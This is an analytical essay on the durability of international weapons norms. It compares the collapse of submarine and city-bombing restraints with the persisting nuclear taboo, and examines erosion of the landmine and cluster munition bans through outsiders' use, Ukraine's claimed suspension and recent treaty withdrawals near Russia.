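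Military culture can differ from military usefulness. A navy with few battleships will naturally value submarines, but armed services also held beliefs that experience contradicted. British bomber crews, for example, went to war committed to destroying factories that they could not find in the dark. The American decision in the Pacific fits Legro's account less well, because American submariners had trained mainly to attack warships.

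Legro's finding implies that a norm's strength should be judged by military planning as well as diplomatic support. Diplomats had done nearly everything they could to support the submarine rule, but the German navy had no other good way to attack British trade. A government that signs a ban without changing how its forces plan to fight has done little to ensure that it will comply.

### How the nuclear taboo grew after 1945

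The first atomic bombs continued the bombing of cities. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* puts the immediate deaths at 70,000 to 80,000 in Hiroshima and 35,000 to 40,000 in Nagasaki. The attacks violated what remained of the norm against bombing civilians, and lawyers still dispute whether they broke the older laws of war. No nuclear taboo existed at the time, and about 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings.

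Some of the scientists who built the bomb had suggested that armies might come to avoid it, as they had mostly avoided poison gas in the Second World War after using it in the First. American officials feared this comparison, and when reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, the War Department tried to minimise them, apparently to keep people from seeing the bomb as a kind of poison.

President Truman did little to make the bomb seem ordinary. On 10 August 1945, after seeing reports and photographs from Japan, he halted further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to contemplate. A year later he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian agency instead of the armed forces. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with lethal chemical and biological ones under the new name "weapons of mass destruction".

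Mass opposition came later. A petition against the bomb gathered 500 million signatures from 1950, but communist organisers had started it and the Soviet Union used it to discredit American weapons. The broader movement grew after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in 1954. Fallout from tests was spreading around the world, and scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk products. By the mid-1950s, polls showed that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first.

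This sequence only partly supports the reinforcement hypothesis. The bombings of 1945 showed what the weapon did to people, but they caused little immediate outrage. The stigma spread about a decade later, when nuclear tests seemed to threaten everyone's health and the Soviet Union had a reason to encourage protests.

The Eisenhower administration tried to reverse the trend. From 1953 it included small nuclear weapons in the plans of all the armed services, and in 1954 NATO adopted plans to use them first against a Soviet invasion. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in speeches and articles that such weapons were no different in kind from conventional ones. By 1958 the campaign had failed, and Eisenhower admitted that using nuclear weapons meant crossing "a completely different line" (quoted in History News Network).

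### When American presidents considered using the bomb

The most informative cases are wars against enemies who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In these wars, q in the decision rule was zero or close to it, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain the restraint. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, used American archives and memoirs to examine three such wars. If the reasons for restraint were purely material, officials should have discussed targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo influenced them, some should also have treated it as an obstacle or described nuclear use as simply wrong.

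During the Korean War, American officials raised both military and political objections to using the atomic bomb. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that they had too few bombs and too few good targets, and that a disappointing result would make the bomb a weaker deterrent. A State Department official warned that the world saw the weapon as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman implied at a press conference that he was considering using it, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

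Eisenhower was more willing to use atomic weapons. By 1953 the American stockpile had grown to 1,187 bombs, up from 250 four years earlier, so shortage was no longer an obstacle. He told his advisers that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, and Dulles complained that world opinion made the weapons unusable. That May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for attacking China if peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions and then hit them with atomic weapons. China agreed to a truce within weeks, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

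Vietnam is a harder test for the deterrence explanation, because the United States lost the war without using its nuclear weapons. In 1965, the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen tried to interest State Department planners in small nuclear devices. He described schemes in which the nuclear explosion would produce only conventional effects on the target, and even one in which it would take place in the United States. The planners rejected them all. Cohen concluded that officials objected to any use of a nuclear explosive in war, whatever damage it did.

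In 1968, while North Vietnamese forces were besieging American marines at Khe Sanh, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington closed it down because they feared a leak. In 1969 Richard Nixon's staff prepared a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes, but Nixon cancelled it after large anti-war protests.

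The Gulf War of 1991 is weaker evidence, since the United States was winning easily with conventional weapons. But it does show that a nuclear threat can be a bluff. American officials hinted at nuclear retaliation if Iraq used chemical weapons, although President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled it out in December 1990.

### Deterrence, prudence or taboo

Deterrence explains much about relations between the nuclear powers. War on the Rocks attributes American and Soviet restraint during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to mutual vulnerability, and argues that the taboo exists but would not by itself prevent nuclear use. Deterrence explains less about American restraint in Vietnam, British restraint in the Falklands in 1982, or Soviet restraint in Afghanistan. It still played some part in Vietnam, because American officials worried that attacking North Vietnam could bring in China and eventually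 the Soviet Union.

The other main rival explanation is a prudential tradition. *Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons in World Politics* (2021) contrasts the taboo, which rests on a sense of what is appropriate, with a tradition based on calculating consequences. On the prudential account, leaders hold back, whether or not they think nuclear use is wrong, because an attack would damage their reputation and show other states that the weapons are usable.

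Tannenwald found little sign that officials in the Korean War worried that using nuclear weapons would encourage others, which counts against the prudential account for the early years. But the Joint Chiefs had other practical objections. The economist Thomas Schelling, in the lecture reposted as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, said there may have been "more than enough reasons" for non-use in Korea. When several causes each seem sufficient, historians can't tell from the archives how much each contributed.

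The taboo and prudence also work together. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, considered nuclear use in Vietnam morally unacceptable. Nixon apparently did not, but he expected an uproar from people who did. The taboo therefore restrained him even though he did not share it, and in his case it enters the decision rule as part of C. *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025) similarly places moral and self-interested restraint on a spectrum, since even a calculating leader faces consequences for acting in ways others think illegitimate.

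The taboo probably restrained the Johnson administration most, where it discouraged officials from even studying the use of nuclear weapons. Under Eisenhower and Nixon, officials still considered using them, but the taboo made that option less attractive. This evidence comes from the United States and may not apply to the leaders of other nuclear-armed states.

### What the comparison isolates

| Restraint | Military value of breaking it | Fear of retaliation | Dividing line | Result |
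|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sinking of merchant ships without warning | High, because obeying made submarines nearly useless against trade | Too weak to prevent use | Clear in law, less clear once merchant ships carried guns | Collapsed within a year in the Atlantic and within hours in the Pacific |
| No bombing of civilians | Air forces thought it high, and could hit little smaller than a city | Strong at first, but gone once both sides were bombing | Unclear, because a missed factory looked like an attack on houses | Collapsed between 1939 and 1942 |
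| No use of nuclear weapons | Disputed, but real in some wars | Very strong between nuclear powers, weak elsewhere | Very clear | Held since 1945 |

The submarine rule was clear, but it collapsed because obeying it meant giving up the weapon's main advantage. The limits on bombing collapsed despite the prospect of retaliation. Each raid did limited damage, both countries found that they could survive it, and soon neither was holding back, so neither could deter the other by threatening to escalate. A nuclear exchange would not start so gradually, because the first few bombs could destroy several cities.

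The line around nuclear weapons is also clearer than the submarine rule was, because it separates one kind of explosive from all others. A government cannot easily cross it by accident or claim that the enemy crossed it first. Schelling called this kind of obvious stopping place a focal point. Tannenwald accepts the idea but notes that the line had to be created, because most American leaders did not see one in 1945.

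Legro's explanation needs an addition to fit the nuclear case. It works fairly well for Korea, since almost no American troops had trained to use atomic weapons on the battlefield and the Joint Chiefs were unenthusiastic. But by the late 1950s every American service had nuclear weapons in its plans, and no president used them. This is probably because Truman had reserved the decision for the president. A submarine captain could break the limits on submarine warfare during an ordinary patrol, but an officer who wanted to use a nuclear weapon had to persuade a politician who would answer to the public for it.

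Three cases are too few to fully separate the effects of usefulness, retaliation and a clear line, especially because nuclear weapons are also far more destructive than submarines or conventional bombs. But the cases do make it implausible that any one of these factors is enough to make a limit hold.

### Nuclear threats since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and he raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. That September he said that his threat to use all available means was not a bluff. In 2023 Russia began moving smaller nuclear weapons to Belarus, and in November 2024 it broadened the conditions for nuclear use in its official doctrine.

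Other governments objected strongly to Russia's nuclear threats. In November 2022, G20 leaders declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", and China and India also criticised nuclear threats. VCDNP's *International Norms, Nuclear Taboo, and the Risk of Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports Tannenwald's view that Russia's threats, and discussion of how it might carry them out, risk making nuclear use seem normal. Tannenwald also thought the strong international response was crucial for reinforcing the taboo. The title of World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* makes a stronger claim than Tannenwald does.

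Russia's nuclear threats don't show whether the taboo would survive an actual use. Nor do they show that Russia came close to an attack, because a government can threaten nuclear use after privately ruling it out, as Bush had in 1990. Nuclear threats also depend on the horror that the taboo expresses. If people regarded nuclear weapons as ordinary artillery, threatening to use them would cause no special fear.

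Threats can still provide evidence about some of the four measures of a norm's strength. The reactions of third parties show that many governments, including some friendly to Russia, want the norm kept. Russia's new doctrine is evidence that the norm is weakening, because it goes beyond speeches and changes the guidance for Russia's armed forces. If other governments conclude that Russia's threats limited Western support for Ukraine, they may want nuclear weapons more, even while the norm against using them remains strong.

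Russia has not carried out its nuclear threats, but the reason is unclear. The taboo may have restrained it, but so may American warnings, Chinese disapproval, or the limited military value of a nuclear strike on scattered troops.

As of 2026 the norm against using nuclear weapons remains unbroken, but some of the agreements around it have ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. Larkin and Goddard warn that the United States, Russia and China are investing in smaller and more precise nuclear weapons, which could blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. A treaty banning nuclear weapons entirely came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it binds only states that were unlikely to use them anyway.

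### Gibbons and Lieber's warning from city bombing

*How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber, 2018) uses the history of city bombing to assess what would happen to the nuclear taboo under two assumptions, and concludes that the norm is much more fragile than most analysts think. People could go on condemning nuclear use after a violation if the taboo rests mainly on moral belief, but if it rests mainly on strategy, each state holds back so that others will too, and a violation removes that reason.

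City bombing is a worrying case because many people in the 1930s thought it abhorrent, yet within a few years governments that had promised to avoid it were burning whole cities. Their public statements still included moral objections, but these had little influence on the choice of targets.

One reply is that the norm against bombing cities was never as strong as the nuclear taboo. The bombing rules of 1923 had no legal force, the promises of 1939 were conditional, and the Royal Air Force had spent two decades preparing to attack industry and morale. Larkin and Goddard point out that norms were contested when air power first appeared. By contrast, no one has used a nuclear weapon in war for eight decades, and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is much easier to see.

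Another reply is that the bombing norm recovered. Baker's (2023) Boston College thesis, *To Bomb or Not To Bomb*, followed the norm from the start of the twentieth century into the twenty-first and found that it repeatedly weakened and strengthened but never disappeared. It was strongest when enforcement was strong, but the dominant power often weakened it. Baker criticises Gibbons and Lieber for studying compliance rather than the norm as a whole. A 1977 treaty prohibited the states that joined it from attacking civilians from the air, and the US Air Force, whose predecessor firebombed Tokyo, now presents its precision as an ethical achievement.

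The norm against bombing cities recovered only after hundreds of thousands of civilians had died, so its recovery offers limited reassurance. If the nuclear taboo took as long to recover, it could return too late to matter. The reply about the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is stronger, provided that smaller nuclear weapons do not erode that line.

### What a single nuclear use would do

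Tannenwald argues that the prohibition is a taboo partly because people believe that breaking it would immediately change the world for everyone. A single use would end the record of non-use that leaders have been reluctant to break, and it would prompt armies everywhere to ask whether the weapon had worked. Some American officers understood this during the Korean War. General Kenneth Nichols recommended using nuclear weapons against China partly to show that the United States was willing to use anything in its arsenal, which Tannenwald interprets as an attempt to stop the weapons from acquiring a special status.

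If the victim or its allies had nuclear weapons, retaliation could end restraint between the two sides regardless of world opinion. Other states might then seek their own nuclear weapons, since neither the taboo nor an ally's promise would look like reliable protection.

The opposing argument is that a nuclear attack would remind people why the taboo exists. Few people now alive remember 1945, and film of burned and irradiated survivors would reach phones within minutes. Governments could respond more severely than they ever did to gas attacks, perhaps by cutting the attacker off from trade or destroying the forces responsible with conventional weapons. If the attacker ended up worse off, others would learn not to expect a benefit from nuclear use. Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s helped produce a stronger treaty even though the initial response was weak.

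The kind of attack would determine which effect was larger. Baker writes that Gibbons and Lieber considered the collateral damage, the strategic consequences, the identity of the violator and the international response when they studied bombing. If the same factors matter for nuclear weapons, the most shocking attack is not necessarily the one most likely to destroy the norm. A strike on a city would kill vast numbers of civilians and invite an overwhelming response, whereas a small weapon that sank a warship far from land might kill no civilians and win a battle.

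The strike at sea would also be easier for the attacker to justify. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that nuclear use would generally be unlawful but could not decide whether this held in extreme cases of self-defence, and some lawyers think an attack on an isolated military target might be legal. The attacker could accept the prohibition on destroying cities but argue that it did not cover this strike. If other governments accepted the excuse, they would replace a simple line between nuclear and conventional weapons with a dispute about size, target and circumstances, much like the disputes over bombing in 1940.

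No case since 1945 can show which argument is right. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a poor guide, because the taboo did not yet exist and no other country had the bomb.

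## Landmines and cluster munitions: use by outsiders and withdrawal by members

Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were standard equipment in armies around the world when campaigners set out to ban them, whereas only a handful of governments had nuclear weapons when the taboo on using them formed. Each campaign won a treaty in about five years, and most governments joined, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The two treaties show what happens to a norm when outsiders keep using the weapon and, later, when some members leave.

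### How governments agreed to ban mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, touches it or comes close. It can stay dangerous for decades after a war. By the mid-1990s, talks under the CCW had produced only modest limits on mines, because every decision needed the agreement of the states that used them most.

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, got around this obstacle by working outside the CCW. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that he hosted 50 governments in Ottawa in October 1996 and closed the conference by inviting them to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. A group of small and medium-sized states drafted the treaty with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, an alliance of non-governmental groups that won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

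Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they can't exempt themselves from any part of the treaty. A member may leave with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

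Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Some outsiders also changed their behaviour. The United States stayed out of the treaty because it wanted mines to defend South Korea, but according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it produced no new ones, supplied none to other countries until 2024, and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Stigma probably contributed to this restraint, although American forces were mostly fighting wars in which minefields would have helped little.

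### How southern Lebanon discredited cluster munitions

The small bombs inside a cluster munition, called submunitions, can hit civilians during an attack, and unexploded ones go on killing people afterwards. The worst case is Laos, where American aircraft dropped about 270 million submunitions between 1964 and 1973. Roughly 30% failed to detonate, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026).

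This harm did not lead to a ban for more than thirty years. The change came when investigators began to document the weapon's effects soon after each war, in a form that diplomats could use. Hiznay, in *Statement on Emerging Challenges to the Convention on Cluster Munitions intersessional meeting*, described the work of Human Rights Watch and other groups. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, they reported that five children in Kosovo had died after handling brightly coloured submunitions, and that an attack on an airfield had gone off target and hit a hospital complex. In 2003, 85 groups formed the Cluster Munition Coalition.

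Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah was the decisive case. The UN estimated that Israeli forces fired as many as four million submunitions into southern Lebanon. Jan Egeland, the UN's humanitarian chief, said that 90% of the strikes came in the last 72 hours of the war, when a ceasefire was already expected. No treaty banned cluster munitions at the time, so critics had to rely on the general rule against indiscriminate attacks.

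The war in Lebanon also undermined the main technical defence of cluster munitions, which was that modern submunitions would leave few duds. Models that had done well in tests did much worse in war. Some models had a second fuse to destroy them if the first failed. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears explosives, found that around 10% of submunitions had failed to explode on impact and that 25% of the self-destructing ones had not worked as intended.

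These findings helped campaigners reverse the burden of proof. When governments asked to exempt particular models from a ban, the Coalition challenged them to show that those models were accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm. Earlier arguments had been about whether an army had used cluster munitions carelessly, but if even a careful army would leave thousands of live submunitions in fields and villages, the stigma belonged to the weapon itself.

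Norway began separate negotiations in February 2007, and governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land (Common Dreams, 2010). The treaty does not cover weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself.

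### Cluster munition use outside the treaty

Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member of the Convention since 2008. But Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them in the year to mid-2026. Iran repeatedly fired them into Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them in Cambodia during a border conflict in 2025. None of the five countries has joined the Convention, so they violated the norm without breaching the treaty. The general law of war still limited how they could use the weapon.

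Cluster munitions were also used in May 2026 in northern Mali, which is a member of the treaty banning them, but investigators could not confirm who was responsible. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) also reports allegations that Israel used them in Lebanon and Palestine, and that Israel or the United States used them in Iran. Investigators could not verify any of these allegations.

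Most of this information comes from the Cluster Munition Monitor and the Landmine Monitor, annual reports by the two campaigns that pushed for the treaties. The campaigns have an interest in showing both that the bans work and that the bans are in danger. But the reports separate confirmed use from allegations, even when the allegations are against governments the campaigners often criticise.

The clean record of the cluster munition treaty's members is impressive, but it partly reflects who joined, because governments that expected to need the weapons tended to stay out. Ukraine, for example, belongs to the mine treaty but not to the cluster munition treaty, and it has used both weapons in its war with Russia. If it had joined the cluster munition treaty too, the members' clean record would probably have ended in 2022.

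A government can uphold one of these norms while violating the other, as Thailand did in 2025. In July it accused Cambodia of laying anti-personnel mines along their border, which would breach the mine treaty, since both countries belong to it. Cambodia denied the charge. Thailand also attacked Cambodia that year with cluster munitions, which no treaty forbade it to use.

American policy on cluster munitions in Ukraine shows that the stigma can affect what outsiders say without stopping them from supplying the weapons. In February 2022 the White House said Russia's reported use of cluster munitions could be a war crime. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send American cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells, and called the decision very difficult. His officials said that no more than 2.35% of the submunitions would fail to explode, and that Ukraine had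 promised not to fire the weapons into cities.

The Americans challenged the norm's application by treating cluster munitions as objectionable but claiming that this shipment was different. That claim relied on the kind of test results that the weapons' use in Lebanon had discredited.

Transfers have continued. In August 2026, the US State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that a Bulgarian company was to take part, although Bulgaria is a member of the Convention. If the Bulgarian government allowed this, it could breach its duty not to assist in transfers. North Korea has also supplied cluster munitions to Russia.

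### Mines in Ukraine

Russia has laid anti-personnel mines throughout the areas of Ukraine it has invaded. This violates the norm, but not the Mine Ban Treaty, which Russia never joined. ICDS, a defence research centre in Estonia, describes the most important example, a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long that Russian forces built in southern Ukraine after losing territory in 2022. The line had dense minefields in front of its trenches and did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

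Ukraine has belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty since the mid-2000s, so any use of anti-personnel mines by its forces breaks binding law as well as the norm. Evidence of such use has grown slowly. The first reports concerned mines in and around Izium, which Russian troops occupied for part of 2022, and Ukraine said it would investigate. In late 2024 Ukraine accepted anti-personnel mines from the United States, which was itself a breach. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) cites photographs and videos that increasingly pointed to new use by Ukrainian forces, and signs that Ukraine was making mines for drones to drop.

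Landmine Monitor (2025) reported only "increasing indications" that Ukraine was using mines. The next year's edition found that Ukraine had been using them, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Ukraine could not leave the treaty during the war, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for this. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that when the country joined, the present circumstances "did not exist and could not have been foreseen". International law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change has radically transformed the state's obligations.

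The ICDS analysis finds Ukraine's argument difficult to sustain, because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. War can hardly count as an unforeseen circumstance for such a treaty, particularly since its drafters barred members from leaving during a conflict. Ukraine's moral case is stronger than its legal one, because it is defending itself against an invader that uses mines freely, and most of the mines it lays endanger its own land and people.

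Ukraine also comes closer than any other member to arguing from reciprocity. Its foreign ministry complained that Russia's mines gave the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". The treaty's drafters had already rejected this reasoning by having members promise not to use mines, whatever their enemies do.

### Six withdrawals by five governments

Lithuania was the first state to leave either treaty. It had never owned cluster munitions, but in September 2024 it gave notice that it would quit the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed in April.

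| Government | Treaty | Exit took effect | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 | To use every opportunity to strengthen deterrence and defence |
| Estonia | Mines | 27 December 2025 | "Exceptional circumstances" caused by Russia's war against Ukraine |
| Latvia | Mines | 27 December 2025 | Greater threats from Russia and Belarus, and the need for more choice of weapons |
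| Lithuania | Mines | 27 December 2025 | The same joint statement as Latvia |
| Finland | Mines | January 2026 | The danger to its security shown by Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| Poland | Mines | 20 February 2026 | The same joint statement as Latvia |

These withdrawals did not violate either treaty, since both allow members at peace to leave. Each government obtained its parliament's approval, gave notice and waited six months. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the parliamentary process "formal, but rushed". All five governments evidently cared about the difference between leaving a treaty and breaking it. They also promised to keep obeying the general law of war.

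Even so, a lawful exit can damage the norm more than a secret violation. A government that lays mines and denies it concedes that mines are shameful, whereas the withdrawing governments announced that they might need them. Estonia invoked exceptional circumstances, which seemed to present its exit as an emergency measure that left the norm valid for others. But the ban applies "under any circumstances", including emergencies, so Estonia was in effect challenging its validity.

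Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to resume making anti-personnel mines. Finland had destroyed its stock of one million by 2015, and Poland had destroyed more than a million by 2016. The Baltic states intend to store mines for a defensive belt along their eastern borders and lay them only if fighting starts.

### What best explains the exits?

Russia's use of mines is the first possible cause of the withdrawals, but simple reciprocity explains them poorly. All five governments joined the treaty knowing that Russia was outside it and kept a huge stockpile. Russia had made them no promise under the treaty, and it had not laid mines on their territory. In its official notice, Estonia blamed Russia's war of aggression as a whole, not its use of mines.

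Russian minefields may still have influenced them by showing that mines work. The ICDS brief argues that the war has demonstrated the military value of mines, and the failed counteroffensive of 2023 is good evidence for that. But the heads of four Nordic Red Cross societies point out on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that military leaders in Estonia and Latvia said publicly, shortly before the exits, that they did not need anti-personnel mines. Finland's proposal to withdraw stated that the military significance of mines was largely the same as before it joined, so on Finland's account the main change was in the danger it faced.

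Fear of invasion better explains which countries left. Estonia, Latvia and Finland border the main part of Russia, while Lithuania and Poland border its exclave of Kaliningrad. No member far from Russia has left either treaty. Fear also explains why they left in peacetime, since Ukraine's experience had shown that a member can't lawfully leave once a war has begun. But fear alone isn't enough to make a government leave, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties.

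Fear of invasion does not fully explain the timing either. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the defence ministers did not recommend leaving the mine treaty until three years later. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) notes that their announcement followed American suggestions that the United States might put conditions on its promise to defend its NATO allies. Doubts about that promise would increase the need for minefields, because these countries could rely less on American aircraft to stop an invasion.

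Doubts about the United States may have hastened the exits from the mine treaty, but they did not start the process. Lithuania decided to leave the cluster munition treaty in 2024, before Donald Trump won the election, and Finland's defence minister was openly considering withdrawal from the mine treaty in December 2024, a month before Trump took office. None of the five governments officially cited doubts about the United States, but this is weak evidence because saying so would have offended an ally and encouraged Russia.

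Fear of invasion is therefore the best single explanation for the exits, and doubts about American support plausibly explain why states acted in 2025. Both fit the idea that the exits were partly signals. Liang reports that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, spoke of leaving the cluster munition treaty, which Poland had never joined. Hiznay thought Lithuania's explanation for leaving was so general that it hardly concerned cluster munitions, and added that Ukraine's freedom to use them had not deterred Russia in 2022.

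States also faced little penalty for leaving. Lithuania told campaigners privately that it had gone ahead partly because some allies had expressed understanding in private. The five states leaving the mine treaty reported similar support from NATO allies. In the decision rule, these private assurances lowered C before anyone had left. Lithuania's first exit may also have encouraged the later ones, but all five governments faced the same threat, so the sequence does not prove that one exit caused another.

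### What other governments did in response

The public reaction was critical but mild. Members of the mine treaty met in Geneva in December 2025, and in their final report they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this wording was too weak. Canada, which had created the treaty and leads NATO's troops in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia.

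The members were firmer with Ukraine. Their report stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", and asked Ukraine to keep working with them. Ukraine did not attend. The other members rejected its argument, which denied future violators an easy precedent, but they did nothing to make Ukraine stop using mines. Few European governments wanted to punish a country they were helping to defend. ReliefWeb's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* describes both the mine use and the attempted suspension as grave breaches.

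In December 2025, 138 states voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions, including 25 that have not joined it. Only Russia and the United States voted against, the United States for the first time. In 2023, Russia became the first country to vote against the equivalent resolution on mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2024).

Members of the cluster munition treaty held their five-yearly review in Laos in September 2026. A draft declaration from July, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), "deeply" regretted Lithuania's departure and warned that it might set a precedent. The draft also condemned the use of cluster munitions by anyone, under any circumstances.

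The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026) proposed that members raise concerns about alleged use, condemn documented use, talk to the armed forces of states that still rely on cluster munitions, and try to prevent further withdrawals. It also proposed counting how many members raise such concerns. This would be a useful measure of third-party reactions, though governments could be counted for making routine statements.

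CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) confirms that the conference agreed a five-year plan. It refers to the campaigners' account, according to which states condemned any use, Thailand admitted using cluster munitions, and Mali faced calls to investigate the attack on its territory. Thailand, which is outside the treaty, may have admitted this because it felt obliged to answer to the treaty's members, or because it saw little reason to hide what it had done.

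Countries have continued to join both treaties. Vanuatu became the 112th party to the cluster munition treaty in March 2026. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the mine treaty in 2025, its first new members since 2017, and Lebanon followed in 2026. The mine treaty now has 162 members, compared with 166 before the exits. The loss is greater than these numbers show, because Finland and Poland have large armies and plausible reasons to use mines, whereas the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu have no armies. Lebanon's decision is more significant because it has recently been at war with Israel and still has minefields to clear.

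### What the casualty figures measure

For 2025, the Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war, its highest figure since 2020. The Cluster Munition Monitor counted 1,063 casualties from cluster munitions, which Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) describes as the second-highest total since its records began. Both counts are probably too low, because many incidents go unreported.

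The two totals may overlap by up to 117 people. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data June 2026* (2026) explains that the mine figure includes people hurt by unexploded submunitions. These submunitions caused 117 of the cluster munition casualties, and the other 946 happened during attacks.

Rising mine casualties are poor evidence that the norm is weakening. The global total for 2025 was 650 higher than the 6,279 first reported for 2024. Syria accounted for 587 of that increase, with casualties rising from 1,015 to 1,602 as civilians returned home after the fall of Assad, often to places that armies had mined years earlier. In Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines widely, casualties fell from 2,029 to 1,891 but were still the highest in the world. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reasonably attributes part of the global total to new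 use, production and acquisition, but these probably explain little of the increase.

The cluster munition figures are a better measure of current conduct because most of the casualties occurred in attacks. Ukraine had 927 of the 1,063 casualties (87%).

### Is the norm eroding everywhere or mainly near Russia?

Among the treaties' members, withdrawals and mine use by governments are concentrated near Russia. All six withdrawals were by countries that border Russia, and Ukraine is the only member government that the latest Landmine Monitor found to have used mines. Elsewhere, armed groups, which are not parties to the landmine treaty, have laid mines in several member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. The accusation against Cambodia remains disputed. Greece has broken the treaty by missing its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile.

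Myanmar, Iran and North Korea have all laid mines recently, but none of them had ever accepted the ban. Their use of mines shows the limits of the norm, but not necessarily that it is weakening, since that would require a change for the worse.

For two decades the United States was the most important example of an outsider that largely behaved as if the norm applied to it, but this has changed. On 2 December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded a 2022 policy that had restricted American use of anti-personnel mines. His memo removed the geographic limits and let commanders decide where to lay mines designed to become inactive after a time, which the treaty also bans. The Biden administration had already sent mines to Ukraine a year earlier, under what it called a "limited exception". Neither decision breached the treaty, because the United States is not a party to it.

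Mines Action Canada (2026) reports new production of cluster munitions in nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Israel is the clearest example of a reversal. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

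Members far from Russia are therefore still keeping to the bans, while some outsiders that used to observe parts of them no longer do. The outsiders' shift could matter more in the long run, because campaigners had always argued that stigma would restrain the powers that refused to sign. It is too early to know how far this shift will go. A permissive American policy on mines does not mean American forces will lay them, and the next president could reverse it, as earlier presidents reversed their predecessors' policies.

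The exits from the mine treaty could also spread. Members of parliament in Denmark, Norway and Sweden have called for their countries to leave, and Nordic Red Cross leaders describe these debates as a consequence of the five withdrawals. The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, rejected the idea, saying there was nothing naive about wanting a world in which the rules of war apply. Denmark has no land border with Russia, so fear of a Russian ground invasion would explain a Danish exit much less convincingly than it explained Estonia's or Finland's.

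## What surveys show about public resistance to weapons

Parliaments approved all five withdrawals from the mine treaty, so voters who cared about mines had a chance to penalize leaving. Their disapproval is part of C, the cost of condemnation in the decision rule introduced earlier. Public disapproval in allied countries is also part of C, because it makes it harder for those countries' governments to stand by a violator.

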